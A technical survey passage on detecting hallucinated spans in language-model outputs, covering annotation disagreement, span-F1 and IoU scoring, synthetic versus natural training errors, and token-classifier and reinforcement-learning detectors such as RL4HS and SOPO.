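Mu-SHROOM covers 14 languages. Its organisers wrote questions about Wikipedia pages, had language models answer them without seeing the pages, and selected fluent answers that seemed to contain errors. Annotators then checked the answers against Wikipedia, which is the source here even though it was not part of the models' prompts.

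Liu and colleagues found odd results in the Chinese portion, where up to six people marked each answer. In an answer about a film director, the majority marked two of the three characters in the word for "producer", although the man was a producer. Only some of the percent signs and brackets in a string of nonsense had marks.

Liu and colleagues instead asked 40 participants to correct the 150 Chinese test answers with as few changes as possible, using Google or GPT-4o to check facts, and treated every deleted word as an error. Each answer had four rewrites. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the Palme d'Or. A participant replaced the title and deleted the sentence about the prize, which no longer applied. Someone marking errors could easily have marked only the title.

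On average, a majority of participants deleted 269 words or characters per answer, compared with 195 that a majority had marked in Mu-SHROOM. Agreement, measured as the share of annotator pairs that treated a word the same way, was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking.

The agreement figure for marking is suspiciously low. People who tossed a coin for each word would agree half the time on average, and people who marked at random but less often would agree more. Perhaps the calculation left out words that nobody marked, where agreement is perfect. The true gap may therefore be smaller than it looks, though rewriting also found more errors. Rewriting also helps in cases like A because it records the corrected sentence, which can show that two participants who deleted different words made the same correction.

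### Language models as annotators

Human annotation is expensive, and several projects use language models to mark errors instead. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared language models with skilled human annotators at marking errors in data-to-text outputs, translation errors and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with the humans, but they made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers and cost far less.

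People do not agree closely with each other about which words are wrong, so moderate agreement between a model and people is a less serious failing than it may seem. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between the spans that different people marked in the same translations reached an F1 of at most 0.51. Agreement between models and people was mostly lower, but some models matched the human level on particular kinds of error, such as mistranslations. Qwen3.5-397B agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other about which segments contained no error, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did very badly at this.

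The score of 0.51 suggests that a perfect score is out of reach for detectors that check support. It is not a ceiling for them, because marking translation errors is a different task and a detector trained on RAGTruth can learn the annotators' habits and match their marks better than an outsider could. *SOPO* trains its detector to treat a span-F1 above about 0.6 as good enough, so that the detector does not learn the noise in the marks.

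Language models tend to mark too much when they annotate RAGTruth-style outputs. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three more generators, with Qwen2.5-32B as the annotator. In the sample its researchers checked, most mistakes were unnecessary marks, especially in question answering and data-to-text writing, and clear misses were rare. Niu and colleagues saw the same tendency in GPT-4-turbo. Human annotators had also marked only 18.4% of the characters it marked, though some of the rest may have been errors the annotators missed.

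*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a Mu-SHROOM entry that imitates the whole crowd of annotators by prompting several language models in parallel, each with a different role, and combining their marks. The models disagree with one another, but not necessarily about the same words as people do.

### Span-F1 and IoU

Once there is a set of human marks, usually called the gold marks, two measures are common. Both treat the marks as sets of character positions. If G is the set of gold characters and D is the set of characters the detector marked, then:

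```
precision = |D ∩ G| / |D|
recall    = |D ∩ G| / |G|
span-F1   = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
IoU       = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|
```

Suppose the gold mark in B is "won damages" (11 characters) and the detector marks "and won damages" (15 characters). Recall is 1 and precision is 11/15, so span-F1 is 0.85 and IoU is 0.73. If the annotator had marked only "damages", the same detector output would get a span-F1 of 0.64. The table gives other cases.

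| Output | Gold mark | Detector's mark | Span-F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | "won damages" | "and won damages" | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| B | "damages" | "and won damages" | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| B | "won damages" | the whole sentence | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| A | "architect", "museum" | "sued" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A | "architect", "museum" | "The architect sued the museum" | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The cases for A are the most troubling. A detector that marks the verb finds the error but scores zero, while one that marks everything from the first word to "museum" scores 0.68. In the ultrasound example, a detector that marked only "20 and 32" would score 0.27, even though correcting those numbers repairs the sentence. The measures are based on agreement with the annotator's choice of words, so marking a broad span is safer than marking a precise one.

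On a single output, span-F1 and IoU always rank detectors in the same order, because span-F1 equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU gives lower scores for partial overlap. The two rankings can differ when scores are averaged over many outputs.

Liu and colleagues object to IoU as a measure of agreement between annotators because it ignores the words that nobody marked and does not extend well to more than two people. For scoring detectors, ignoring those words is an advantage, because otherwise a detector could score highly just by leaving most of the text unmarked.

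Short marks make both measures unstable. *SOPO* notes that when an error is only a few words long, a one-token difference can reduce span-F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. Coarse gold marks penalize detectors that mark only the wrong words. *CORTEX* also uses a dataset that has only sentence labels, and treats every word in a faulty sentence as an error, so a detector that marked exactly "won damages" in B would score 0.28.

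### Outputs without errors, and ways of averaging

C has no error, so its set of gold characters is empty. If the detector also marks nothing, precision and recall are both zero divided by zero. *SOPO* sets the score to 1 in this case when it rewards its detector during training. If the detector marks any character of C, the score is 0.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are combined. Yu and colleagues pool the corpus, adding up the overlapping, wrongly marked and missed characters of all outputs and computing a single span-F1 from the totals. The alternative is to compute span-F1 for each output and take the mean.

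In an invented example, a detector marks the error in B exactly, finds 40 of the 200 unsupported characters in a long answer, and wrongly marks "took" in C.

| Output | Gold characters | Marked characters | Overlap | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Long answer | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |

The mean is 0.44 and the pooled score is 0.38. If the detector had marked nothing in C, the mean would rise to 0.78, but the pooled score would only go from 0.383 to 0.389. A tiny false alarm in a correct output lowers the mean sharply because averaging gives every output the same weight. It barely changes the pooled score, which the long answer mostly determines because pooling weights every character equally.

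Averaging scores across responses can reward a detector that marks nothing. In RAGTruth, 56.9% of the responses have no human marks, so such a detector would get a mean of 0.57 under *SOPO*'s rule for empty outputs, but a pooled score of zero. However, a pooled score gives little weight to short false alarms on harmless rewordings like C. For an application where most outputs are correct, it is worth reporting separately how often the detector marks a correct output.

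Pooling also gives more weight to tasks with more errors. About 65% of the spans in RAGTruth come from data-to-text writing, so a pooled score mainly reflects how well a detector checks descriptions of restaurants and bars.

### Why scores for whole responses are higher

Detectors also score much lower at locating errors than at judging whether a whole response contains any. Niu and colleagues' detector, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, had an F1 of 78.7 for responses and 52.7 for spans (on a scale of 0 to 100). For *SOPO*'s detector, the scores were 84.8 and 63.3.

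The main reason is that a verdict on a response can be right even when the marks are wrong. If a detector marks "leaking" in B, it correctly reports an error but gets no credit for locating it. Yu and colleagues found an extreme case on RAGTruth++. When asked directly for the faulty spans, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 72.7 for responses but only 8.1 for spans.

A detector that flags everything also scores higher on whole responses than on spans, because faulty responses are much more common than faulty words. Across all of RAGTruth, flagging every response would give an F1 of 60. Marking every character in the summaries would give a span-F1 of only about 6, if the share of unsupported characters is close to the 3% for words.

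Differences between tasks can also raise a detector's response-level score. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the task may correlate with the error label, because errors are much more common in data-to-text writing. A detector that flagged only the data-to-text responses, and flagged all of them, would have an F1 of 61 on the whole corpus without checking any statements. It couldn't locate the wrong spans this way, because recognising a data-to-text response doesn't show which of its words are wrong.

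## Manufactured and real errors as training data

A detector that marks words or arcs needs many labelled examples. RAGTruth supplies them for three tasks, but most tasks have no comparable dataset, because human annotation is expensive and a good generator makes few errors to mark. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) adds that natural errors are unpredictable and differ between generators. Many researchers therefore manufacture errors by changing correct text. They know which words they changed, so labelling takes almost no extra work. However, a detector trained on these errors may learn to recognise the changes instead of checking whether the source supports the text.

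Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide errors by origin. *Natural* errors are ones a generator makes in ordinary use. *Semi-natural* errors also come from the generator, but researchers provoke them, for instance by withholding a document it needs. *Synthetic* errors are ones someone creates on purpose.

### Rules and bad paraphrases

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a detector called FactCC on errors made by four simple rules. They picked random sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the articles support by definition. They also reworded sentences by translating them into another language and back, and labelled these versions correct too. The four rules are shown here with shortened examples from the paper.

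| Rule | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a name for another from the article | coach Guy Luzon had said | coach Bordeaux had said |
| Swap a number for another from the article | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Swap a pronoun | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Add or remove a negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |

They also repeated or deleted random words so that the detector would tolerate clumsy writing. Deleting a word such as "not" can create an error in an example that is still labeled "correct". The process produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them wrong.

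These rules cannot produce A or B. Swapping a name replaces only one party, so the two never trade roles. No rule adds a new event, such as winning damages. Most of the detector's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which Kryściński and colleagues found easy for people to spot but hard to write as rules.

FactCC still did far better than the alternatives available in 2019. On 503 sentences from real summarisers, its balanced accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 51.5% for the same model trained on MNLI. A version that also highlighted the suspected error scored 72.9%, and its highlights overlapped with crowd workers' highlights at an F1 of 0.67, although half of the sentences in that overlap test had no error.

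The arc model's original training data came from the worst outputs of a paraphrase model. These errors look more like a generator's own mistakes, but nobody controls which types occur.

### The 2021 comparison

In 2021, Goyal and Durrett tested whether a detector trained on errors made by either method can find real ones. They used about 50,000 rule-based examples for each of the summarisation datasets CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and 40,000 examples based on the tenth-best paraphrases of reference summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, first on held-out synthetic examples and then on real summaries with human labels.

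| Training errors | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, synthetic | CNN/DailyMail, real | XSum, synthetic | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | sentence model | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| Rules | arc model | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Paraphrases | sentence model | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
| Paraphrases | arc model | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |

Every detector learned its synthetic data almost perfectly, but on real XSum summaries all four scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only about a quarter of XSum summaries are free of errors, so each score on the 500 test summaries has a standard error of two to three points, and none is clearly better than chance. Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training, because on CNN/DailyMail it rose steadily while accuracy on real summaries fluctuated.

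Goyal and Durrett then trained on 2,000 XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked the unsupported words. The arc model reached 78.7% and the sentence model 65.6%. At least for summaries of this type, a few thousand real errors trained far better detectors than tens of thousands of synthetic ones. But on CNN/DailyMail, the best detector trained on these human labels reached only 55.9%, well below the 76.7% from simple rules.

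### Why the scores collapsed

Goyal and Durrett attribute these results to the kinds of error in each dataset. They examined 100 XSum summaries from BART, then a leading summariser, and found that 60% of the errors were extrinsic. FactCC's rules take new names and numbers from the article itself, so the training data they produce contains little invented content.

Only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in Goyal and Durrett's sample contained an error. Most of these errors were intrinsic and arose when a summariser shortened or merged sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in hospital after a trip there. The rule-based data also contained errors about events, but nearly all of these were swapped pronouns.

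This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the rules failed to imitate real errors on both datasets but still worked moderately well on one. The examples labeled correct probably matter too. For CNN/DailyMail, the rule-based data used sentences from the articles, which are supported. For XSum, Goyal and Durrett treated the journalists' summaries as correct, although Maynez and colleagues had found unsupported words in 77% of them. A detector trained on such examples learns to treat invented details as supported. The 2021 comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of unrealistic errors.

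Changing the summariser affected accuracy much less than changing the dataset did. Goyal and Durrett tested the arc model on four summarisers trained on XSum, training it with and without examples from the summariser under test. Leaving those examples out changed accuracy by less than three points in each case, and raised it in three of the four. An annotated set may therefore remain useful for a new generator that does the same task in the same style.

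### From marked words to arcs

The annotators marked words, so Goyal and Durrett label an arc as unsupported if the word at either end is marked. FactGraph-E later used the same rule for its edges.

The rule can mislabel correct arcs. Suppose the source is again the museum sentence, the output is "The architect repaired the leaking roof", and an annotator marks "repaired the leaking roof".

| Arc | Label under the rule | Does the source support it? |
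|---|---|---|
| repaired → architect | unsupported | no |
| repaired → roof | unsupported | no |
| roof → leaking | unsupported | yes |

If the annotator had marked only "repaired", all three labels would be right. The same problem could arise in an example from Goyal and Durrett. The output wrongly says that games were arrested, but the source does mention seven games, so the arc between "seven" and "games" is correct. Marking "games" would make that arc count as an error.

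Converting the model's arc labels back into word labels loses more information. Goyal and Durrett count a word as wrong if any of its arcs is wrong. In B, a mark on "won damages" makes three arcs unsupported: "sued" to "won", "won" to "museum" and "won" to "damages". A model that labelled every arc exactly as the rule does would then flag "sued", "won", "museum" and "damages". Only "won" and "damages" were marked, so its word-level F1 on B would be only 0.67.

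### Learning from sentence labels alone

Marks on words are scarcer than verdicts on whole sentences, so Goyal and Durrett also trained an arc model on verdicts only, an approach called weak supervision. It relies on two constraints. In a correct sentence, every arc must be supported. In a faulty one, at least one arc must be unsupported, and it must be an arc that the source does not contain. Training maximises this objective:

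```
L = log  Π p(a)          for all arcs a in F
  + log( 1 − Π p(a) )    for all other arcs a of the output
```

Here p(a) is the model's probability that arc a is supported, and Π multiplies the probabilities. For a correct sentence, F contains all the arcs and only the first term applies. For a faulty sentence, F contains the arcs that also occur in the source. The second term is then the log of the probability that at least one of the remaining arcs is wrong.

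In A, the remaining arcs are the ones from "sued" to its subject and object. If the model gives both a probability of 0.9, the expression inside the second logarithm is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Lowering either probability to 0.1 raises the expression to 0.91, and lowering both raises it only to 0.99. The objective thus pushes the model to give one arc a low probability, but it doesn't indicate which arc is wrong or how many are.

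It also assumes that every arc shared with the source is correct. If an output's only error is a dropped "nearly", all its arcs are in F. The second term is then the logarithm of zero, so the example is unusable.

The weakly supervised arc model had a balanced accuracy of 70.9% on XSum, between those of the sentence model and the fully supervised arc model. The next table shows how well each arc model located the errors, on a scale of 0 to 100.

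| Unit | Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcs | marked words | 69.7 | 78.2 | 73.7 |
| Arcs | sentence verdicts | 54.9 | 76.6 | 63.9 |
| Words | marked words | 57.5 | 74.7 | 65.0 |
| Words | sentence verdicts | 56.2 | 62.3 | 59.1 |

The marks clearly helped, but the word scores are less impressive than they look because XSum summaries contain so many errors. Huang and Lane report that 46.6% of the words were unsupported in 2,000 summaries from the same study by Maynez and colleagues. At that rate, a detector that marked every word would have an F1 of about 64, just below the better arc model and above the weakly supervised one. This comparison is rough because Goyal and Durrett's test set also includes journalists' summaries. The share of unsupported arcs is probably higher still, because an arc counts as unsupported if either end is marked, so flagging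 every arc would also score well.

### Errors designed by editing meaning

Later researchers tried to make synthetic errors more realistic. In *AMRFACT*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023) edit the meaning of a sentence instead of its words. They parse a correct summary sentence into an AMR graph, change the graph, and have a language model turn it back into text. Swapping a verb's agent and patient produces the kind of error in A. Other edits replace a verb with its antonym, turn permission into obligation, change a date or place, reverse "before" and "after", or add words that are not in the article.

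An edited sentence may still mean the same as the original, and training on it as an error teaches the detector to reject harmless rewording. It may also stray so far from the article that it is too easy to reject. Qiu and colleagues therefore drop an edited sentence if an entailment model gives it a score of 0.9 or more for following from the original, or if BARTScore rates it as too unlikely given the article. Of 141,570 edited sentences, about 7,900 ended up in the final data.

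They trained the same classifier, which judges whole summaries, on each training set and tested it on summaries from BART and similar systems. The table gives the average balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

| Training data | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| Edited meaning graphs | 61.1% | 68.2% |

Filtering FactCC's data improved results by 8.4 points, even though it discarded 92% of the examples. After filtering, the graph edits were only 2.4 points better than the rules, and on XSum the two were practically equal (64.1% and 63.8%). Removing bad examples therefore helped more than creating subtler ones. The filter still depends on real errors, because Qiu and colleagues chose its thresholds using human-labelled summaries.

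The range of errors seems to matter too. Mistakes in the order or cause of events made up 3.7% of the graph-based data, yet leaving them out lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 63.4%, more than leaving out any other kind did.

### Errors inserted by language models

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors into text. ChatGPT first rewrote Wikipedia passages as blog posts, tweets and other genres. The models then added errors one type at a time, with tags around the old and new wording to show each error's location and correction. The researchers used the resulting 35,074 examples to train FAVA, a detector based on Llama 2 7B that marks errors and proposes edits.

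A prompt can specify any mixture of errors, and the mixture used to train FAVA was deliberately even, with about 15% for each of six types. Real errors were far less evenly distributed. When people annotated answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2, wrong names, dates and similar details made up 48.3% of the errors, and invented things made up 14.1%. An even mixture gives a detector more examples of rare errors, but it may also make the detector predict them too often.

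On these real answers, FAVA's average F1 for finding the right type of error in a sentence was 47 to 48, compared with 34 to 43 for prompted GPT-4. FAVA could consult retrieved documents and GPT-4 could not, so FAVA's higher scores could be due to retrieval rather than its training data. ChatGPT with retrieval scored 24 to 28, but it was a weaker model than GPT-4.

### Real errors with automatic marks

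Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, let generators make their own errors and automate only the marking. To build their dataset, PsiloQA, they follow four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes questions with correct answers.
2. Other language models, 24 in all, answer the questions without seeing the passage.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the correct answer, and marks the words that conflict with them.
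4. Filters remove refusals, subjective questions and questions that make no sense without the passage.

This produced 63,792 training examples in 14 languages. The marking cost an estimated $535, compared with roughly $3,000 for the much smaller question-answering part of RAGTruth. On 100 English answers, GPT-4o's marks had an IoU of 71.0% with the combined marks of three people, who agreed with one another at 76.8%. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses GPT-4o in the same way to mark real summaries, on the grounds that synthetic errors lack the patterns found in text written by language models.

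Rykov and colleagues describe PsiloQA's errors as natural, but Belikova and Rykov later class them as semi-natural, which fits better. Every error is a model's own, but the models answered from memory and so guessed at names and dates. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model has the passage in its prompt and is more likely to misread it or add to it, so PsiloQA trains detectors on a different situation.

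A multilingual encoder trained on PsiloQA's English examples reached an IoU of 58.5% on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, compared with 40.3% when the same encoder was trained on RAGTruth's question-answering data. But PsiloQA has over four times as many English examples, and its answers come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, which also answered without the source. On two other test sets, the difference in IoU was less than three points.

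### Do the detectors transfer?

Huang and Lane tested detectors with different training data on human-marked outputs. The table gives their span-level F1 for four tasks.

| Detector | Errors in its training data | Answers from passages | Answers from memory | Biographies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA model | provoked, marked by GPT-4o | 0.072 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.359 |
| FAVA | inserted by language models | 0.696 | 0.319 | 0.244 | 0.376 |
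| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | natural, marked by people | 0.865 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | no detector training | 0.603 | 0.402 | 0.525 | 0.495 |

The answers from passages all come from RAGTruth, and the scores in that column may overstate how well detectors locate errors. Niu and colleagues' own Llama 2 detector had a span-F1 of 0.527 on RAGTruth as a whole. Huang and Lane report scores as high as 0.865, probably because they average over answers and give full credit for leaving a correct answer unmarked. If so, even a detector that marked nothing would score well, because most of these answers contain no error. FAVA's 0.696 would then be weak evidence that it can locate errors.

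The PsiloQA model scores so low there because it marks errors in answers that have none. About four in five of its training answers contain an error. Training on realistic errors is not enough if errors are much more common in training than in use.

The columns for answers from memory and for biographies are more informative, because no detector has the advantage of familiar data there. On both tasks, the detector trained on human marks did little or no better than the PsiloQA model, and GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, did better. Human marks seem to help most when the new outputs resemble the annotated ones. Goyal and Durrett found much the same when they moved from XSum to CNN/DailyMail.

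Synthetic data can also contain patterns that reveal an inserted error without any check against the source. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, built a dataset of answers based on the output of software tools. In one class of inserted error, the assistant offered an action that no available tool could perform, and 99% of these examples ended with a question starting "Would you like". Two other classes could be identified by answer length. Ivanov and colleagues reworded the endings and added correct examples with the same patterns, but other datasets may still contain such shortcuts if their makers never looked for them.

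Signs that a machine wrote the error are harder to remove, and a detector can learn to flag those signs instead of the error. *Lost in Speech* (2026) trained detectors on synthetic false news in Russian and Kazakh, and they did as well on real articles as on synthetic ones. But when a language model rewrote truthful Russian articles without changing the facts, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 35% to 100%. A second detector flagged 59% of the rewritten articles, compared with 89% of synthetic false ones, so it had learned something about truth as well as style. A detector like the first would be useless on generated text, because all of that text is machine-written.

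*HalluPeer* (2026), which covers false statements in scientific peer reviews, provides better evidence of transfer. A detector trained only on inserted errors caught all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 reviews of conference papers. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, about 250, so only around one in 14 flags was correct. Its F1 on whole reviews fell by just 0.01 to 0.02 when a different language model inserted the errors, which suggests that it had not merely learned patterns in one model's errors.

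Natural errors from one generator can also be used to train a detector for another. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect made-up names and details. A classifier for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on text from Llama 3.1 8B as on Mistral's own, with AUCs within 0.02 of each other. These classifiers detect claims that are factually false rather than claims that a source does not support, but the result agrees with the XSum experiment, in which training data from other summarisers worked about as well as data from the one under test.

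## Detectors that mark spans directly

Some detectors mark unsupported words directly. Their results can be compared with human marks as they are, whereas judgments about arcs, relations or claims must first be converted back into words. Some of these detectors classify every token of the generated text, and others are language models that quote the unsupported phrases. The newest ones are trained with reinforcement learning to reason about the text before quoting from it.

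### Classifying every token

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues published summaries and translations with each token labeled as supported or unsupported by the source, and Huang and Lane include this dataset in their benchmark. A detector that predicts such labels is a token classifier. It processes the source and the output together and estimates how likely each output token is to be unsupported.

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built a token classifier on ModernBERT, an encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. The original BERT accepts only 512, while an average RAGTruth example has 801. LettuceDetect works in four steps:

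1. It joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of at most 4,096 tokens, with separators between them.
2. ModernBERT computes a vector for each token that reflects the whole sequence.
3. A classification layer turns the vector of each answer token into a probability that the token is unsupported.
4. Neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 become a span.

The training data are RAGTruth's human marks, and only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss. If the classifier gave "won" a probability of 0.8, "damages" 0.9 and every other word in B less than 0.5, it would mark exactly "won damages". If "won" got only 0.45, the classifier would mark only "damages", and the span-F1 would fall from 1 to 0.78.

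The arc model also encodes both texts, but it classifies pairs of words. A token classifier has no separate output for the relation between "sued" and "architect", so in A it can only flag the words that annotators tend to mark in such cases. If annotators disagree about which words to mark, the verb and both nouns could all get probabilities just below 0.5, and the detector would mark nothing.

The large version of LettuceDetect, with 396 million parameters, has a span-F1 of 58.9 on RAGTruth, compared with 52.7 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 detector that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned. Kovács and Recski had to write their own scoring code for spans, so a small part of the gap could come from the scoring. LettuceDetect can check 30 to 60 examples per second on a single GPU. It is weakest on summaries, where it finds only 35.5% of the marked characters.

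### Asking a language model for the phrases

A general language model can mark spans without special training. The prompts in *SOPO* contain the source, the output, and instructions to reason in numbered steps and then list the unsupported phrases, or give an empty list if there are none. A program then searches the output for each phrase to find its position.

The program can't find a phrase in the output if the model rewords it instead of quoting it. *Beyond Document Grounding* reports this problem for outputs that were instructions for editing code. Short phrases can also be ambiguous. If the model lists "the museum" and the output mentions the museum three times, the program can't identify which mention is wrong.

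Letting the model reason before it answers usually helps. The table gives Huang and Lane's average span-level F1 over six tasks.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.383 | 0.425 |

Much of Qwen3-4B's gain from reasoning comes from fewer false alarms. Its average score on outputs without annotated errors rose from 0.13 to 0.67. Each of these outputs scores 1 if the model marks nothing and 0 otherwise, so without reasoning the model marked something in about 87% of them. OLMo, by contrast, rarely marked anything, and reasoning raised its score on outputs with errors from 0.28 to 0.39.

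Reasoning made some models worse in Huang and Lane's detailed results, although they write that it improved every model on every task. Qwen3-4B became slightly worse on biographies and translations. OLMo's score fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on answers from passages, presumably because most of those answers contain no marked error, so a model that rarely marks anything scores well.

They also used a program to optimise the prompts, with five examples per task. This left GPT-5-mini's average unchanged. Its scores improved on summaries and answers from passages but dropped on biographies and on questions it had to check against documents retrieved afterwards.

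### Rewarding correct spans

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, found that reasoning alone made almost no difference to a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose average span-F1 was 16.0 without reasoning and 16.2 with it. They then sampled up to 100 answers per output and kept the one closest to the spans that human annotators had marked. As the number of samples grew, the best answer improved much more when the model reasoned. This selection method can't be used in practice because it requires the human annotations. But if a model sometimes produces good answers, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent.

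Their method, RL4HS, starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each output, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. The reward is its span-F1, or 1 if neither the annotators nor the model marked anything. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = ( reward − group mean ) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

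This reward is unintentionally easier to get on correct outputs. The model gets the full reward there just by returning an empty list, while on a faulty output it has to find the error and match the annotator's boundaries. An invented example with four sampled answers for C and four for B shows the result.

| Output | Marked text | Reward | Advantage | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | nothing (three answers) | 1.00 | +0.58 each | +0.29 each |
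| C | "took" | 0.00 | −1.73 | −0.87 |
| B | "and won damages" | 0.85 | +1.64 | +1.64 |
| B | the whole sentence | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| B | "leaking" | 0.00 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| B | nothing | 0.00 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The four empty answers have an average advantage of +0.23, and the four that mark something average −0.23. Training would therefore push the model to mark less. Su and colleagues measured the same bias in Qwen2.5-7B on all three RAGTruth tasks. During GRPO training, the model's precision stayed fairly high while its recall gradually fell.

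In Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), Su and colleagues multiply the advantages for correct outputs by 0.5, a value they chose on a validation set. Giving a smaller reward for empty lists on correct outputs would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. With CAPO, the averages shrink to +0.01 and −0.01 (last column of the table), so the pressure to mark nothing almost disappears.

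With CAPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's average recall on RAGTruth rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, while its precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%. Its F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9. Most of the improvement came from data-to-text writing, where F1 rose by 4.1 points. F1 fell by 0.3 points on summaries.

The same base model scored 50.1 after ordinary supervised training on the human marks. Su and colleagues plausibly conclude that learning to reason greatly helps with this task, but the supervised model neither reasoned nor went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The lead was also smaller for models with 14 billion parameters, where the reasoning model scored 58.3 and the supervised model 55.4.

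Some of what RL4HS learns carries over to new tasks. When Su and colleagues trained it on two of the RAGTruth tasks and tested it on the third, it did better than reasoning models without this training, such as Qwen3, and was competitive with GPT-5. But all three tasks use the same annotation rules, so the model may have learned the annotators' habits as well as how to check a source.

The model's written reasoning is less convincing than its scores. In one example, a restaurant description mentions catering services, which the business record does not list. The untrained model wrongly reasoned that the record included them. After training, the model correctly marked "catering services", but its explanation was vague, "suspecting potential candidates of typo or misinterpretation". Su and colleagues nevertheless present this as a systematic consistency check. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues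 found that such detectors' wrong predictions are strongly associated with reasoning that does not refer explicitly to evidence in the source.

### Training with guiding questions

GRPO also learns nothing from an example if every sampled answer gets the same reward. This happens on hard examples, where all the answers may score zero. SOPO, from October 2026, adds a second language model, the teacher, to help the model being trained, the student, with such cases. Training proceeds as follows:

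1. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reasons about an output and lists the unsupported spans.
2. If its span-F1 is above 0.6, the exchange ends.
3. Otherwise, there is a 60% chance that the teacher, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters, gives feedback. The teacher's prompt includes the human marks. It has to name the step where the student's reasoning first went wrong and ask a guiding question, without revealing the answer.
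4. The student tries again, for at most six attempts in total.

If the student had accepted all of B, for instance, the teacher might ask what the source says about how the lawsuit ended.

The reward starts as the average span-F1 of all attempts, so the student can't raise its reward by failing first to get a hint. SOPO then deducts 20% of this average for every attempt after the first. Scores of 0.3 and then 0.9 average 0.6, so the reward is 0.48. In testing, the student has one attempt and no teacher.

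The researchers compared several kinds of feedback on RAGTruth.

| Feedback during training | Span-F1 |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 60.2 |
| Analysis of the mistake | 59.5 |
| Short instruction, such as to check the numbers | 60.8 |
| Analysis and the correct evidence | 61.7 |
| Guiding question | 62.3 |
| Analysis and guiding question | 63.3 |

Questions seem to matter most, since analysis alone did no better than GRPO. Revealing the evidence raised rewards early in training but lowered the test set score.

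Over ten test runs, SOPO averaged 63.3, compared with 59.5 for GRPO and 59.8 for CAPO from the same starting point. The 95% confidence interval for SOPO's lead over GRPO is 1.3 to 6.6 points. This interval accounts for variation between test runs and examples, but not between training runs, because *SOPO* does not repeat training with different random seeds.

The lead also depends on the student model, at 1.9 points for one with 1.7 billion parameters and only 0.4 for an older one with 8 billion. *SOPO* reports a much larger gain, from 0.31 to 0.56, on a group of very short faulty phrases, but this group makes up half a percent of the test set, or at most 14 responses.

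Training with SOPO takes 19% more computation than training with GRPO, but the resulting model takes less computation to run because it writes about 750 tokens per output instead of 1,250. The penalty for extra attempts appears to discourage long reasoning.

### Results on RAGTruth

The table gives pooled scores from *SOPO* on the original RAGTruth labels.

| Detector | Training for the task | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
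|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 42.9 | 30.7 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 43.6 | 41.8 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 44.2 | 32.8 | 67.7 |
| o3 | none | 51.8 | 43.8 | 63.2 |
| RL4HS-14B | reinforcement learning | 58.3 | 60.5 | 56.3 |
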